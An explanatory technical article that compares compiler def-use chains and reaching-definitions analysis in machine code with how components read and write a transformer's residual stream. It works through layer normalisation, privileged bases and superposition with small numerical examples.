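# Def-use chains over registers compared with reads and writes in a transformer's residual stream

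## Definitions and uses in machine code, and reads and writes in a transformer

A def-use chain is a data structure from compiler theory. It links an instruction that puts a value into a register or memory cell to every later instruction that may read that value. Compilers build them to optimise programs. Binary analysts, who study programs without their source code, rebuild them from the machine instructions to see where a value came from and what it affected.

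A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, also has shared storage. For each token it processes, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and each part of the network reads its input from that vector and adds its output to it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which algorithms a trained network runs, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a binary back into readable source code. If the comparison holds, a transformer should contain something like def-use chains. To find them, some researchers multiply out the network's weights, some record a single run on a single input, and some hold that the storage must first be split into separate cells like registers.

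### Reaching definitions and chains over registers

An x86-64 processor has sixteen 64-bit general-purpose registers, with names such as RAX and RDI, and a memory in which each byte has a numeric address. A *definition* is an instruction that writes a register or memory cell, and a *use* is an instruction that reads one. Many instructions are both. For example, `add rax, rcx` reads RAX and RCX and writes their sum into RAX. If another instruction then writes RAX, it overwrites the sum, and compiler writers say that the later definition *kills* the earlier one. A definition *reaches* a point in the program if at least one path leads from it to that point with no kill on the way. This wording is close to that of the compiler textbook quoted in Alphonce's (2020) lecture slides.

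A def-use chain links a definition to every use it reaches. Compiler slides from the University of Michigan describe these uses as "possible consumers" of the value, with the label "maybe". They are only possible consumers because a program may never take some of the paths in its flow graph, on any run.

Two equations compute which definitions reach each point in a program. For each instruction n, gen(n) is the set of definitions that n makes, and kill(n) is the set of all other definitions in the program that write to the same storage. in(n) and out(n) are the sets of definitions that reach the points just before and just after n.

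```
out(n) = gen(n) ∪ (in(n) − kill(n))
in(n)  = union of out(p) over all predecessors p of n
```

*Generalizing Data-flow Analysis* (Lin, 2015) states the equations for reaching definitions in words. A definition reaches the end of instruction n if n makes it, or if it reaches the beginning of n and n does not kill it. It reaches the beginning of n if it reaches the end of any predecessor, meaning any instruction that can run immediately before n. Compilers usually solve the equations for whole basic blocks, which are straight runs of instructions with no jump into or out of the middle. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign's *Global Dataflow Analysis* classifies gen and kill as local because they can be computed from a block alone, and in and out as global because they depend on the rest of the program.

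Six instructions with one branch are enough to see the equations work. The function below receives an argument in RDI.

```
1        mov  rax, 5
2        mov  rcx, 1
3        test rdi, rdi
4        je   done
5        mov  rax, rdi
6  done: add  rax, rcx
```

Instruction 3 checks whether RDI is zero, and instruction 4 jumps to `done` if it is. (The check leaves its result in the processor's flags, which instruction 4 reads. That is a short chain of its own, and the table leaves flags out.)

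| n | gen | kill | in | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | {5, 6} | ∅ | {1} |
| 2 | {2} | ∅ | {1} | {1, 2} |
| 3 | ∅ | ∅ | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| 4 | ∅ | ∅ | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| 5 | {5} | {1, 6} | {1, 2} | {2, 5} |
| 6 | {6} | {1, 5} | {1, 2, 5} | {2, 6} |

The predecessors of instruction 6 are instruction 4, when the jump happens, and instruction 5, when it does not. The union of their out sets contains both definitions of RAX: instruction 1 sets it to 5, and instruction 5 copies RDI into it. Instruction 5 kills the definition from instruction 1, but only on its own path, so def-use chains lead to instruction 6 from instructions 1, 2 and 5. On any one run, though, only one of the two definitions of RAX supplies the value that instruction 6 adds to RCX.

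The equations for a loop can have several solutions, because each instruction in the loop is indirectly its own predecessor. A spurious definition can satisfy the equations if it is in every set around the loop, since each set then gets it from the one before. The usual remedy is to start with every set empty and recompute until nothing changes, as slides from Harvey Mudd College demonstrate on a seven-instruction program. This gives the smallest solution, which contains only definitions that arrive along an actual path.

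*Datalog Disassembly* (Flores-Montoya and Schulte, 2019) presents a disassembler and demonstrates its register analysis on a fragment of the download program wget that contains a loop. An instruction before the loop sets RBX to −624. Inside the loop, one instruction loads eight bytes from an address computed from RBX, and a later one adds 24 to RBX. The analysis finds four links from instructions that set RBX to instructions that read it. The load and the addition both read the initial value on the first pass, and both read the result of the previous addition on later passes. The loop also contains a function call, and the links hold across it only because the analysis assumes that called functions follow the Linux convention for which registers they must preserve. Flores-Montoya and Schulte chose not to analyze the called function to check this, giving up completeness for speed.

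### Giving each definition its own name

Kill sets exist because programs reuse names. RAX in instruction 1 above and RAX in instruction 6 have the same name but hold unrelated values. Static single assignment form, which many compilers use internally, removes this reuse by giving every definition a new name.

```
      rax_1 = 5
      rcx_1 = 1
      if rdi_0 = 0 goto done
      rax_2 = rdi_0
done: rax_3 = φ(rax_1, rax_2)
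      rax_4 = rax_3 + rcx_1
```

The φ (phi) line marks a place where two paths meet and stands for the version from whichever path the run took. It is not a machine instruction. With this addition, every name has exactly one definition, no definition can kill another, and the def-use chain of `rcx_1` is every line where `rcx_1` appears. The φ now represents the uncertainty about which definition reaches a use, which the union expressed before.

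Renaming definitions into single-assignment form still requires knowing where they are killed. In lecture notes, Perkins (2004) contrasts renaming, which keeps track of versions, with global data-flow problems, which use the original names and need kill information to record when a value stops being available. Both approaches are easy for registers, because each instruction names the registers it touches, but not for memory, and some tools for binaries don't use single-assignment form. *FuzzRDUCC* (Feng, Singer and Marnerides, 2025) extracts def-use chains from binaries with the analysis framework angr, using its reaching-definitions analysis instead.

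### Where recovery from real binaries turns approximate

Source code has variables, but a compiled binary has only registers and memory. In *Beyond the Edge of Function*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) examined 163,643 binaries for four processor architectures and found that optimising compilers move variables from the stack, the memory where functions keep their local data, into registers. They also found that nearly half of all variables pass through more than one function. Flores-Montoya and Schulte's analysis stops at every call, so it can't follow such a variable's chain from one function into the next. Feng and colleagues use chains to guide a fuzzer, a program that feeds software mutated inputs until it crashes. Tracking every chain would slow the fuzzer too much, so they keep mainly those that cross from one function to another.

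Even registers with different names can overlap. EAX is the lower 32 bits of RAX, AX the lower 16, and AL the lowest 8. A write to EAX sets the upper half of RAX to zero, so it kills any earlier definition of RAX. Flores-Montoya and Schulte therefore treat the 32-bit and 64-bit names as one register, so when an instruction writes EDX, their analysis records a definition of RDX. A write to AL, however, leaves the other 56 bits of RAX unchanged. If an instruction puts the hexadecimal number 1122 into RAX and another then puts 01 into AL, RAX holds 1101. A later use of RAX depends on both definitions, on every path and every run. An analyst can split the register into smaller parts and track each separately, or can treat the write to AL as an instruction that uses the old RAX and defines a new one. Both methods are exact if the analyst knows the boundaries between the parts.

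For memory, the instructions alone don't always determine which write a read depends on. *NEUDEP* (Pei, She and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-line example. One instruction stores RBX at the address in RAX, and a later one loads RDI from address 3. In one recorded run RAX holds 3, so the load reads the stored value. In another RAX holds 5, and the load reads zero. The instructions are the same in both runs, so whether a chain links them depends on the value of RAX at run time.

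An analysis that doesn't run the program must therefore allow for every address the store might write to. If it can show that the store writes to exactly one cell, it makes a *strong update*, which replaces the record for that cell and kills the earlier definition. If the store might write to any of several cells, the analysis can only make a *weak update*, which adds the new definition to each candidate's record and removes nothing. In the equations, a weak update has a gen set and an empty kill set.

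*BDA* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a small function that sets two variables, i and j, to zero. One branch then decides which of two pointers, p and q, points to i and which to j, and a second branch decides whether the program stores 1 through p or through q. When the analysis merges these paths, each store may write to either variable, so both stores are weak updates. For the final value of i, the analysis lists the initial zero and both stores, and it does the same for j. Each entry is correct for some path, but the lists don't record that every run changes exactly one of the two variables.

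More often, the problem is that the lists contain wrong entries. For two decades the standard method for bounding addresses has been value-set analysis, which Balakrishnan and Reps proposed in 2004. It represents the possible values of an operand as a strided interval, meaning a lower bound, an upper bound and a step between values, and it treats two accesses as possibly dependent when their intervals share an address. As Zhang and colleagues explain, adding two intervals means adding the bounds and taking the greatest common divisor of the steps. Suppose one operand can be 0, 4 or 8 (step 4) and another 0 or 6 (step 6). Their sum can be 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 14, but the rule gives every even number from 0 to 14, including 2 and 12, which never occur. Over a whole program these extra values accumulate until many accesses appear able to touch any address, and a store of that kind is a weak update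 to the entire memory.

One way to limit the damage is to decide in advance what the cells are. *Disa* (2025), a paper on machine-learned disassembly, describes a faster method called BPA that divides memory into disjoint blocks, ideally one for each local variable or data structure. BPA assumes that arithmetic on a pointer into one block never produces a pointer into another, so the quality of the result depends on where the block boundaries fall. Coarse blocks scale better but give less precise answers, and the compiler doesn't record the right boundaries in the binary.

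Zhang and colleagues gave up the guarantee of finding every dependence. Their tool samples whole paths through the program, interprets each one separately with a single value per executed instruction, and then pools the dependences. In a function with five checks in a row, each of which may exit early, choosing either side of every branch with equal odds would take the full path once in 32 tries on average. Their method instead weights each branch by the number of paths behind it, so all six paths come up equally often. On a standard set of test programs, the tool missed 0.19% of the memory dependences that occurred when they ran the programs on standard inputs. It reported about a sixth as many dependences as value-set analysis, on the programs where that analysis finished, and about one seventy-fifth as many as Alto, an older tool that does not follow values through memory. The miss rate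 is stronger evidence than the shorter lists, which are better only if the omitted dependences were false. Runs on standard inputs cannot establish that for dependences they never trigger.

Pei and colleagues reported in 2022 that a neural network trained on code and records of its execution predicted memory dependences 1.5 times as precisely and 3.5 times as fast as the best earlier method. They also reported that the path-sampling tool could take more than 12 hours on a single program.

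In *Formally Verified Binary-level Pointer Analysis*, Verbeek, Shokri and colleagues (2025) built an analysis with a machine-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, a write never lands outside the region the analysis assigns to it. By their count, about 28% of the instructions in a typical x86-64 program write to memory. They tested whether the analysis could place each write in the right one of three areas: the current function's stack frame, the program's global data, or the heap, which holds memory allocated as the program runs. The analysis never excluded an area that a write went on to use, but its average precision was 94.7% for stack writes, 93.0% for global writes and 50.2% for heap writes.

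The heap score of 50.2% is not far above what an analysis would get for giving no answer at all. Under the paper's formula, answering "anywhere" for a write that only ever touches the heap scores a third. The scores listed for two earlier tools go down to 3.6%, below what that formula allows, so the comparison between tools may not be like for like. The test also checks only whether the analysis names the right area of memory, which is much easier than naming the cell, as a def-use chain requires. In a second experiment, on more than a million instructions, the paper's most exact representation gave some definite pointer for 85.22% of memory writes. For most of the rest, the analysis could list only the inputs and allocations used to compute the address.

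Partial overlap occurs here, as it did with AL. An eight-byte read can begin in the middle of an eight-byte value that another instruction stored. Verbeek and colleagues explicitly assume that such accesses never involve pointers. Many tools make the same kind of assumption without stating it.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position in the text it predicts the next token. For each position it keeps one vector of width d, the *residual stream* at that position. In small models d is a few hundred, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. The *embedding*, a matrix W_E with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, supplies the stream's initial content. Each subsequent layer consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The components in these layers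 read from the stream by linear projection and add their results back to it, whereas a `mov` instruction replaces the contents of its destination. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all outputs so far.

A transformer component corresponds to an instruction in machine code, its write to a definition, and its read to a use. The layers run in a fixed order and a single pass through the network contains no jumps, so there is only one path to consider. The residual stream has no equivalent of register names. Its d coordinates have no special standing, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behaviour. A *write direction* therefore specifies where a component writes. It is a vector in the stream's space, and the component adds some multiple of it to the stream. A *read direction*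 specifies what the component reads, which is the dot product of that direction with the stream. Two directions can be at any angle to each other, and models use this to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

An MLP *neuron* is the simplest case, with one read direction and one write direction. It takes the dot product of the stream with its read direction, adds a constant, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its write direction, scaled by the result, to the stream. Suppose the stream has width 2 and holds (3, 1), and the neuron has read direction (1, −1), write direction (0, 0.5), no constant, and a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged. The dot product is 3 − 1 = 2, so the neuron adds 2 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 1) and the stream becomes (3, 2). Neurons work on one position at a time, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many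 of them as the stream has dimensions. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings together, but the division into reading and writing is the same.

*Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head works in a small space of its own, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and has four matrices, which Elhage and colleagues regroup into two. The head's output at position i comes about as follows:

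```
v_j = W_V x_j                  value: what the head reads at position j
r_i = sum over j of A_ij v_j   mix of the values, with weights A_ij
h_i = W_O r_i                  what the head writes at position i
```

Substituting the lines into one another gives h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j. The product W_O W_V is the head's *OV matrix*, a d by d matrix that is the same for every input and determines what the head writes for any content it reads. Because the head's inner space is small, the OV matrix can read at most 64 or 128 independent directions of the stream and write into no more than that.

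The weights A_ij form the attention pattern. For each pair of positions, the head computes a query at i, W_Q x_i, and a key at j, W_K x_j, and takes their dot product as a score. The score is therefore x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j, and the product W_Q^T W_K is the *QK matrix*. A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if there are two positions with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. In the language models discussed here, a head can attend only to its own position and earlier ones.

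A head reads the stream three times, for its queries, keys and values, and an earlier component can affect it through any of the three. The split between the QK and OV matrices also has a parallel in the store and load of Pei and colleagues' example. The OV matrix is like the part of an instruction that is visible in the binary. The attention pattern is more like the address in RAX, because the QK matrix is fixed but the positions it selects depend on the text.

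A typical transformer applies *layer normalisation* to the stream before each component reads it. The standard form subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. Every step except the division is linear or adds a constant, so one can fold it into the weights of the component that reads. The division is harder to handle because the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the size of every reading shifts a little with what earlier components have written. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis on the grounds that it amounts to a variable scaling.

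The last reader is the *unembedding*, a matrix W_U that turns the final stream at a position into one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the logits gives the predicted probabilities of the next token. The smallest possible transformer has zero layers, so the unembedding directly reads what the embedding wrote. Elhage and colleagues write this model as the product W_U W_E, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. Because the model can't move information between positions, the best it can do is approximate how often one token follows another in the training text, for instance that "Barack" often comes before "Obama". Multiplying the two matrices gives the whole link between definition and use, without running the model. In a model with one attention head, the unembedding reads the sum of two writes, one from the embedding and one from the head.

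## Why every write reaches every later reader

### The stream as a sum of writes

A deeper model adds more writes, but the stream remains a plain sum of them. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the vector that layer ℓ receives at position i as

```
x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + sum of Δ_c(i) over all components c before layer ℓ
```

Here emb(t_i) is the embedding of the token at position i, and Δ_c(i) is what component c wrote there. The term pos(i) is a learned vector for the position, which GPT-2 and some other models add at the start. The equation is exact. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) builds up the same sum one layer at a time, which makes clear which outputs each component can read. The heads in a layer read the same stream in parallel, so none reads another's output. The MLP that follows reads the stream after those heads have written to it.

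A reading is a dot product with the stream, and the stream is the sum of everything written to it. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so every reading is exactly the sum of one contribution from each writer. Suppose the stream has width 2 and only two components have written to it. Component A wrote (2, 0) and component B wrote (1, 3), so the stream holds (3, 3). Two later readers measure it along different directions.

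| | Reading along (0, 1) | Reading along (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| From A's write, (2, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| From B's write, (1, 3) | 3 | 2.83 |
| Whole stream, (3, 3) | 3 | 4.24 |

For this split, an analyst has to record what each component wrote during the run, because many other pairs of writes, such as (3, 0) and (0, 3), also add up to (3, 3).

The attention score x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j contains the stream twice, so it splits exactly by pairs of writers rather than by single writers. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, has 145 earlier writers if each MLP layer counts as one: 132 heads, 11 MLP layers, the embedding and the position vector. Each of its scores therefore has 145 × 145 = 21,025 terms. Wang groups these terms by whether a given writer contributes through the key, the query, or both, and proves that the last group adds no separate channel.

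### Chains between everything

Nothing in this arithmetic overwrites anything. In the equations for reaching definitions, every component has an empty kill set, and with no jumps each step has exactly one predecessor. The equations shrink to a running list:

```
out(n) = gen(n) ∪ in(n)
in(n)  = out(n − 1)
```

Every write therefore reaches every later read. A write at position j is in the stream only at that position, though, where later neurons read it. Later heads at j and at every following position also read it, through their keys and values.

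A compiler's def-use chain records that a value may reach a use. In the residual stream, every write is certain to reach every later reader, so the relation is useless on its own. In the table above, A's write reaches the reader along (0, 1) but contributes nothing to the reading. A GPT-2 with random weights has exactly the same chains as the trained model, because the chains follow from the order of the layers. They therefore give no information about what a particular model has learned.

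Even a small model has many possible links. In GPT-2 small, each head in the second layer can read from 12 earlier heads, each head in the third from 24, and so on up to the twelfth layer, which gives 9,504 ordered pairs of heads. Each pair can be linked through the later head's keys, queries or values, so there are 28,512 possible links between heads. Wang counts about 623 million pairs of neurons in the same model, and about 130 billion candidate connections of all kinds in Pythia-6.9B. With this many links, any useful notion of a chain has to weigh them.

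### The accumulator

Ordinary machine code has a close relative of the residual stream. Programs often total things up in one register:

```
mov rax, 5
add rax, rbx
add rax, rcx
```

Each `add` defines RAX and so formally kills the previous definition, but the 5 is still part of the sum. The kill means only that RAX no longer holds exactly 5. To find what contributed to the final total, an analyst has to follow the chain backwards from the last `add`, through the one before it, to the `mov`.

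The residual stream can be treated as one big register. Each layer then reads the old vector and defines a new one, which kills the old, so a single chain runs through every layer. The stream can also be treated as a collection of separate writes, with a chain from each write to every later reader. Either way, the chains are the same for all models of the same shape.

Dividing the storage helps separate the writes. Programmers sometimes pack two counters into one 64-bit register, one in each half, so that adding 1 raises the lower counter and adding 2³² raises the upper one. As long as the lower counter doesn't overflow, an analyst who knows this layout can replace the chain of additions with two separate chains. A residual stream can be divided by direction in the same way. If A writes only along (1, 0) and another component writes only along (0, 1), a reader of either direction picks up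 only one of the writes. But no one has written down the layout for the stream.

### Directions without names

The stream's d coordinates can't serve as that layout, because rotating all the reads and writes together leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If everything in the width-2 example is rotated by 45 degrees, A's write becomes (1.41, 1.41), B's becomes (−1.41, 2.83), and the reader along (0, 1) becomes a reader along (−0.71, 0.71). It still reads 0 from A and 3 from B. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no *privileged basis*, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes one set of axes special.

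Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any others. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature should spread thinly over all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates. They first replaced layer normalisation, which depends slightly on the coordinates, with a version that gives the same result in any rotated set of axes. The outliers remained. They then rotated every matrix of the trained model at random, which changed its loss by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. Finally, they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as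 well as the ordinary one, and the outliers disappeared.

So the model's computation doesn't need special coordinates, and something in training produces them. The three researchers tentatively attributed them to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since models trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis.

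More recently, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coordinates carry meaning as well as large values. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, they compared 12 language models, three of which are not transformers. They matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate of another on some sentences, then measured the correlation on different sentences. They repeated the comparison after rotating one model's axes at random, which leaves all distances between its representations unchanged. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The gap is tiny, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 comparisons, and they also matched linguistic features and recordings of brain activity better than rotated ones did. They still fell well short of the best axes the researchers could find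 by rotation. The coordinates are therefore not entirely arbitrary, but this hardly matters for a def-use analysis, because an axis only marginally better than a random direction cannot serve as a register name.

### What layer normalisation does to the split

Components read the stream after layer normalisation, so the exact split does not hold for their readings. In the width-2 example, suppose each reader divides by the root mean square of the stream, as in RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean. The root mean square of (3, 3) is 3, so the reader along (0, 1) now gets 3/3 = 1. Without A's write, the stream would be (1, 3) and its root mean square about 2.24. The reading would then be 1.34, about a third higher, even though A writes nothing along (0, 1).

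According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), a component that writes more strongly shrinks the contribution of every other component in the network, and removing a component amplifies the others. In the appendix to their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that treating the layer normalization divisor as a variable scaling makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers.

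The common remedy is to freeze the divisor at its value on a given run, so that every reading splits exactly again. In the example, B supplies 1 and A supplies 0. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how far this frozen split differs from the effect of removing a component. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they compared the head's frozen share of the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the divisor. They studied only one reader, the unembedding, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average the two numbers differed by 49% of the size of the real effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

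They then removed layer normalisation from the model, replacing one divisor at a time with a constant and retraining briefly after each step. The discrepancy necessarily fell to 0%, because the two calculations are the same when the divisor is constant. Loss rose only slightly. Compared with copies that had the same extra training but kept their normalisation, loss on held-out web text was 0.07 higher for GPT-2 small and 0.03 higher for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family. However, GPT-2 XL also became extremely overconfident on a few sequences from another dataset. Analysts can therefore get an exact split, but in a slightly different model from the one they set out to study.

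The 49% doesn't make the frozen split wrong, because the split measures how much of a reading came from a given write, which is close to what a def-use chain records. Removing the write shows what the reading would have been without it. The two results rarely differ for a register, where a read returns the value of one definition, but they differ at every read in the residual stream.

### Newer architectures

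The residual stream is an exact sum of earlier writes in transformers that normalise each component's input and leave the stream itself unchanged. Some networks instead normalise the stream after every addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies one of them, the chess program Leela, and points out that this transforms the stream at each layer and makes its dependence on earlier writes non-linear.

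Two recent designs change the sum itself. In Attention Residuals, whose formula is given in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer receives a weighted sum of all earlier outputs. A softmax computes the weights from those outputs, whereas the standard stream weights them all equally. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses this design, according to its developer, Kimi. The other design, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), runs several streams side by side. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, writes its output back to all of them with a second set of weights, and mixes the streams with a small matrix. All of these weights depend partly on the input. Every weight in both designs is positive, so each write still reaches every later reader, but its strength varies with the text.

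The parallel streams are also numbered, which makes them the nearest thing in a current language model to named registers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical attention or MLP layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively uses about two of the model's four streams. Streams 0 and 1 are the main source for most reads in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 in the second half. Turning off the mixing in the second half raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.9%, compared with 41% for the first half. So in the later layers, what a component writes to one stream mostly stays there. But each stream holds 4,096 values, so knowing the stream's number narrows the search for a definition only a little.

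### Which parts of the comparison carry over

For the standard transformer, the terms of data-flow analysis correspond as follows.

| Machine code | Residual stream | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: an instruction sets a register | A component adds a vector to the stream | Approximate: it adds to the content and does not replace it |
| Use: an instruction reads a register | A component measures the stream along its read directions | Approximate: the divisor depends on all writes |
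| Kill: a later definition ends an earlier one | No operation does this, though a later write can cancel an earlier one | Absent from the architecture |
| Register name | A direction, which carries no label | Absent |
| Width: 64 bits | d numbers, of which a head reads or writes a limited number of directions | Approximate: the total is fixed, but the parts have no set boundaries |
| Order of execution | Layers run in one order with no jumps | Exact, and simpler than in most programs |
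| Aliasing: two names or addresses cover the same storage | Two directions are not at right angles | Approximate: the overlap is a matter of degree |

Programs and the residual stream differ most in kind in how aliasing works. AL is either part of RAX or not, and two addresses either coincide on a given run or don't, but two directions in the residual stream can overlap to any degree. Experiments on trained models would have to settle whether a write that cancels an earlier one should count as a kill.

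### Three views of what a chain is

Researchers agree that every write reaches every later reader, but disagree about how to measure the strength of each link. On one view, the weights are enough. Multiplying a later component's read weights by an earlier component's write weights gives a virtual weight, which describes how the later component picks up whatever the earlier one writes. The virtual weight is the same for every input.

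Others object that such products show only which connections a model could use. They hold that a chain exists only for a given input, because the attention patterns, the divisors and the active neurons depend on that input. Wang similarly distinguishes a map computed from the weights, which covers every connection they permit, from a graph of the connections used on one prompt.

The remaining view is that heads and neurons are the wrong endpoints for a chain in either case. Each may write several unrelated things into overlapping directions, so a link between two components can mix many chains. On this view, an analyst must separate the stream into cells that each hold one thing, as names and addresses do for a program's storage, before looking for definitions and uses.

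## How superposition makes storage overlap

### More writers than dimensions

The residual stream is too narrow to work like a set of registers, with every component writing along its own direction at right angles to all the others. A typical MLP layer has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues gave this example in their 2021 framework, and added that about as many neurons are still to come and must read from the same stream. Attention heads add to the crowding. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a stream of width 768. Each layer has 12 heads that can each write into 64 dimensions, so the heads of a single layer could fill all 768.

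These counts overstate the demand, because many neurons are inactive on any given input and several may write the same thing. The stream has to hold *features*, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually assume that each feature lies along a single direction. Features also seem to outnumber dimensions. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, whose stream has orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. The number depends on the extraction method, which can split one feature into several, but splitting can't easily explain so large a gap.

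Models use superposition to represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

### What a reader gets back

Suppose feature j has a write direction w_j of length 1 and is present in amount a_j. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the stream is the sum of these writes. A reader that measures feature i along w_i gets

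```
x       = sum over j of a_j w_j
w_i · x = a_i + sum over j ≠ i of a_j cos(w_i, w_j)
```

The reader should get only a_i. Everything after the plus sign is *interference*, a false reading caused by other features whose directions are not at right angles to w_i. A positive cosine raises the reading and a negative cosine lowers it. A nonlinear function can cut off a false reading below zero, which is why *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind. Overlap also affects edits, because changing one feature disturbs the others that share its directions (*Spectral Superposition*, 2026). In def-use terms, the reader of feature i has a strong link to whatever wrote feature i and a weak link to whatever wrote each overlapping feature.

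A component's read direction doesn't have to match the feature's write direction, though. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, keep the two separate, so interference depends on the dot product of one feature's read direction with another's write direction. Take their example of a feature for cats and a feature for happiness, and suppose "cat" writes along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6. A reader of "cat" along (1, 0) gets a false 0.6 whenever "happy" is present in amount 1. A reader along (1, −0.75) gets exactly 1 from "cat" and 0 from "happy", and a reader along (0, 1.25) gets the reverse. Both features can therefore be read correctly even though their write directions overlap.

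Garg and his co-authors construct large sets of features whose write directions are all nearly parallel to one another and whose read directions are also nearly parallel to one another. Linear readers can still recover these features to within a small error, but an analyst who compared only the write directions would conclude that the features cannot be separated.

This kind of exact recovery works for at most d features. Recovering m features exactly requires the table of dot products between their read and write directions to have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives it rank m. But the directions have only d dimensions, so the table's rank is at most d. With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable.

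### When training produces overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when a network stores features this way. Their network takes a list x of n feature amounts and tries to reproduce it:

```
x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b)
```

W has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n. Multiplying x by W compresses the n features into m numbers, and column i of W is the write direction of feature i. Multiplying the result by the transpose W^T reads each feature back along the same direction. The network then adds a constant from b, called a bias, to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The network has no attention heads or layers.

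The researchers varied two properties of the features. *Sparsity* is the probability S that a feature is zero on a given input; otherwise its amount is a random number between 0 and 1. *Importance* is the weight of the feature's squared error in the training loss. Without the ReLU, the network gave each of the m most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest, regardless of sparsity. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as features were often present. As features became sparser, it began to store additional ones in non-orthogonal directions, starting with the less important features and gradually extending to the most important.

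Storing an additional feature lowers the loss when that feature is present, but its interference raises the loss when other features are present. If features are sparse, this interference rarely matters because few of them are present at once. The ReLU reduces the interference further. If two features write in exactly opposite directions and only one is present, the reading for the other is negative, and the ReLU turns it into a correct zero.

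The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can give the dimension to one feature, W = [1, 0], or store both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. With the second option, it can't represent both features at full strength because their writes cancel. The best solution jumps directly from one option to the other as sparsity and relative importance change.

For 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature had. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared overlaps of all the vectors, including its own, with its direction. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions, each matching a shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon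 and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted). The features formed small groups at right angles to one another, so most features interfered only with others in their own group.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is easy to work through by hand. The toy network learned it when given two dimensions and five equally important features, each present on 5% of inputs. Each feature's direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours (cosine 0.31) and 144 degrees from the other two (cosine −0.81). In the table, the features are numbered around the pentagon, each present feature has the value 1, and the bias is −0.31.

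| Present | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, raw reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Feature 1, after bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3, raw reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Features 1 and 3, after bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the readers of its neighbours each get a false 0.31, which the bias removes. The bias also lowers the true reading to 0.69, and the trained network compensates with slightly longer vectors. When features 1 and 3 are both present, reader 2 gets a false 0.31 from each, and the bias removes only half of the 0.62 total. Readers 1 and 3 get 0.19 each, which the bias reduces to zero. The network therefore outputs only feature 2, which is absent.

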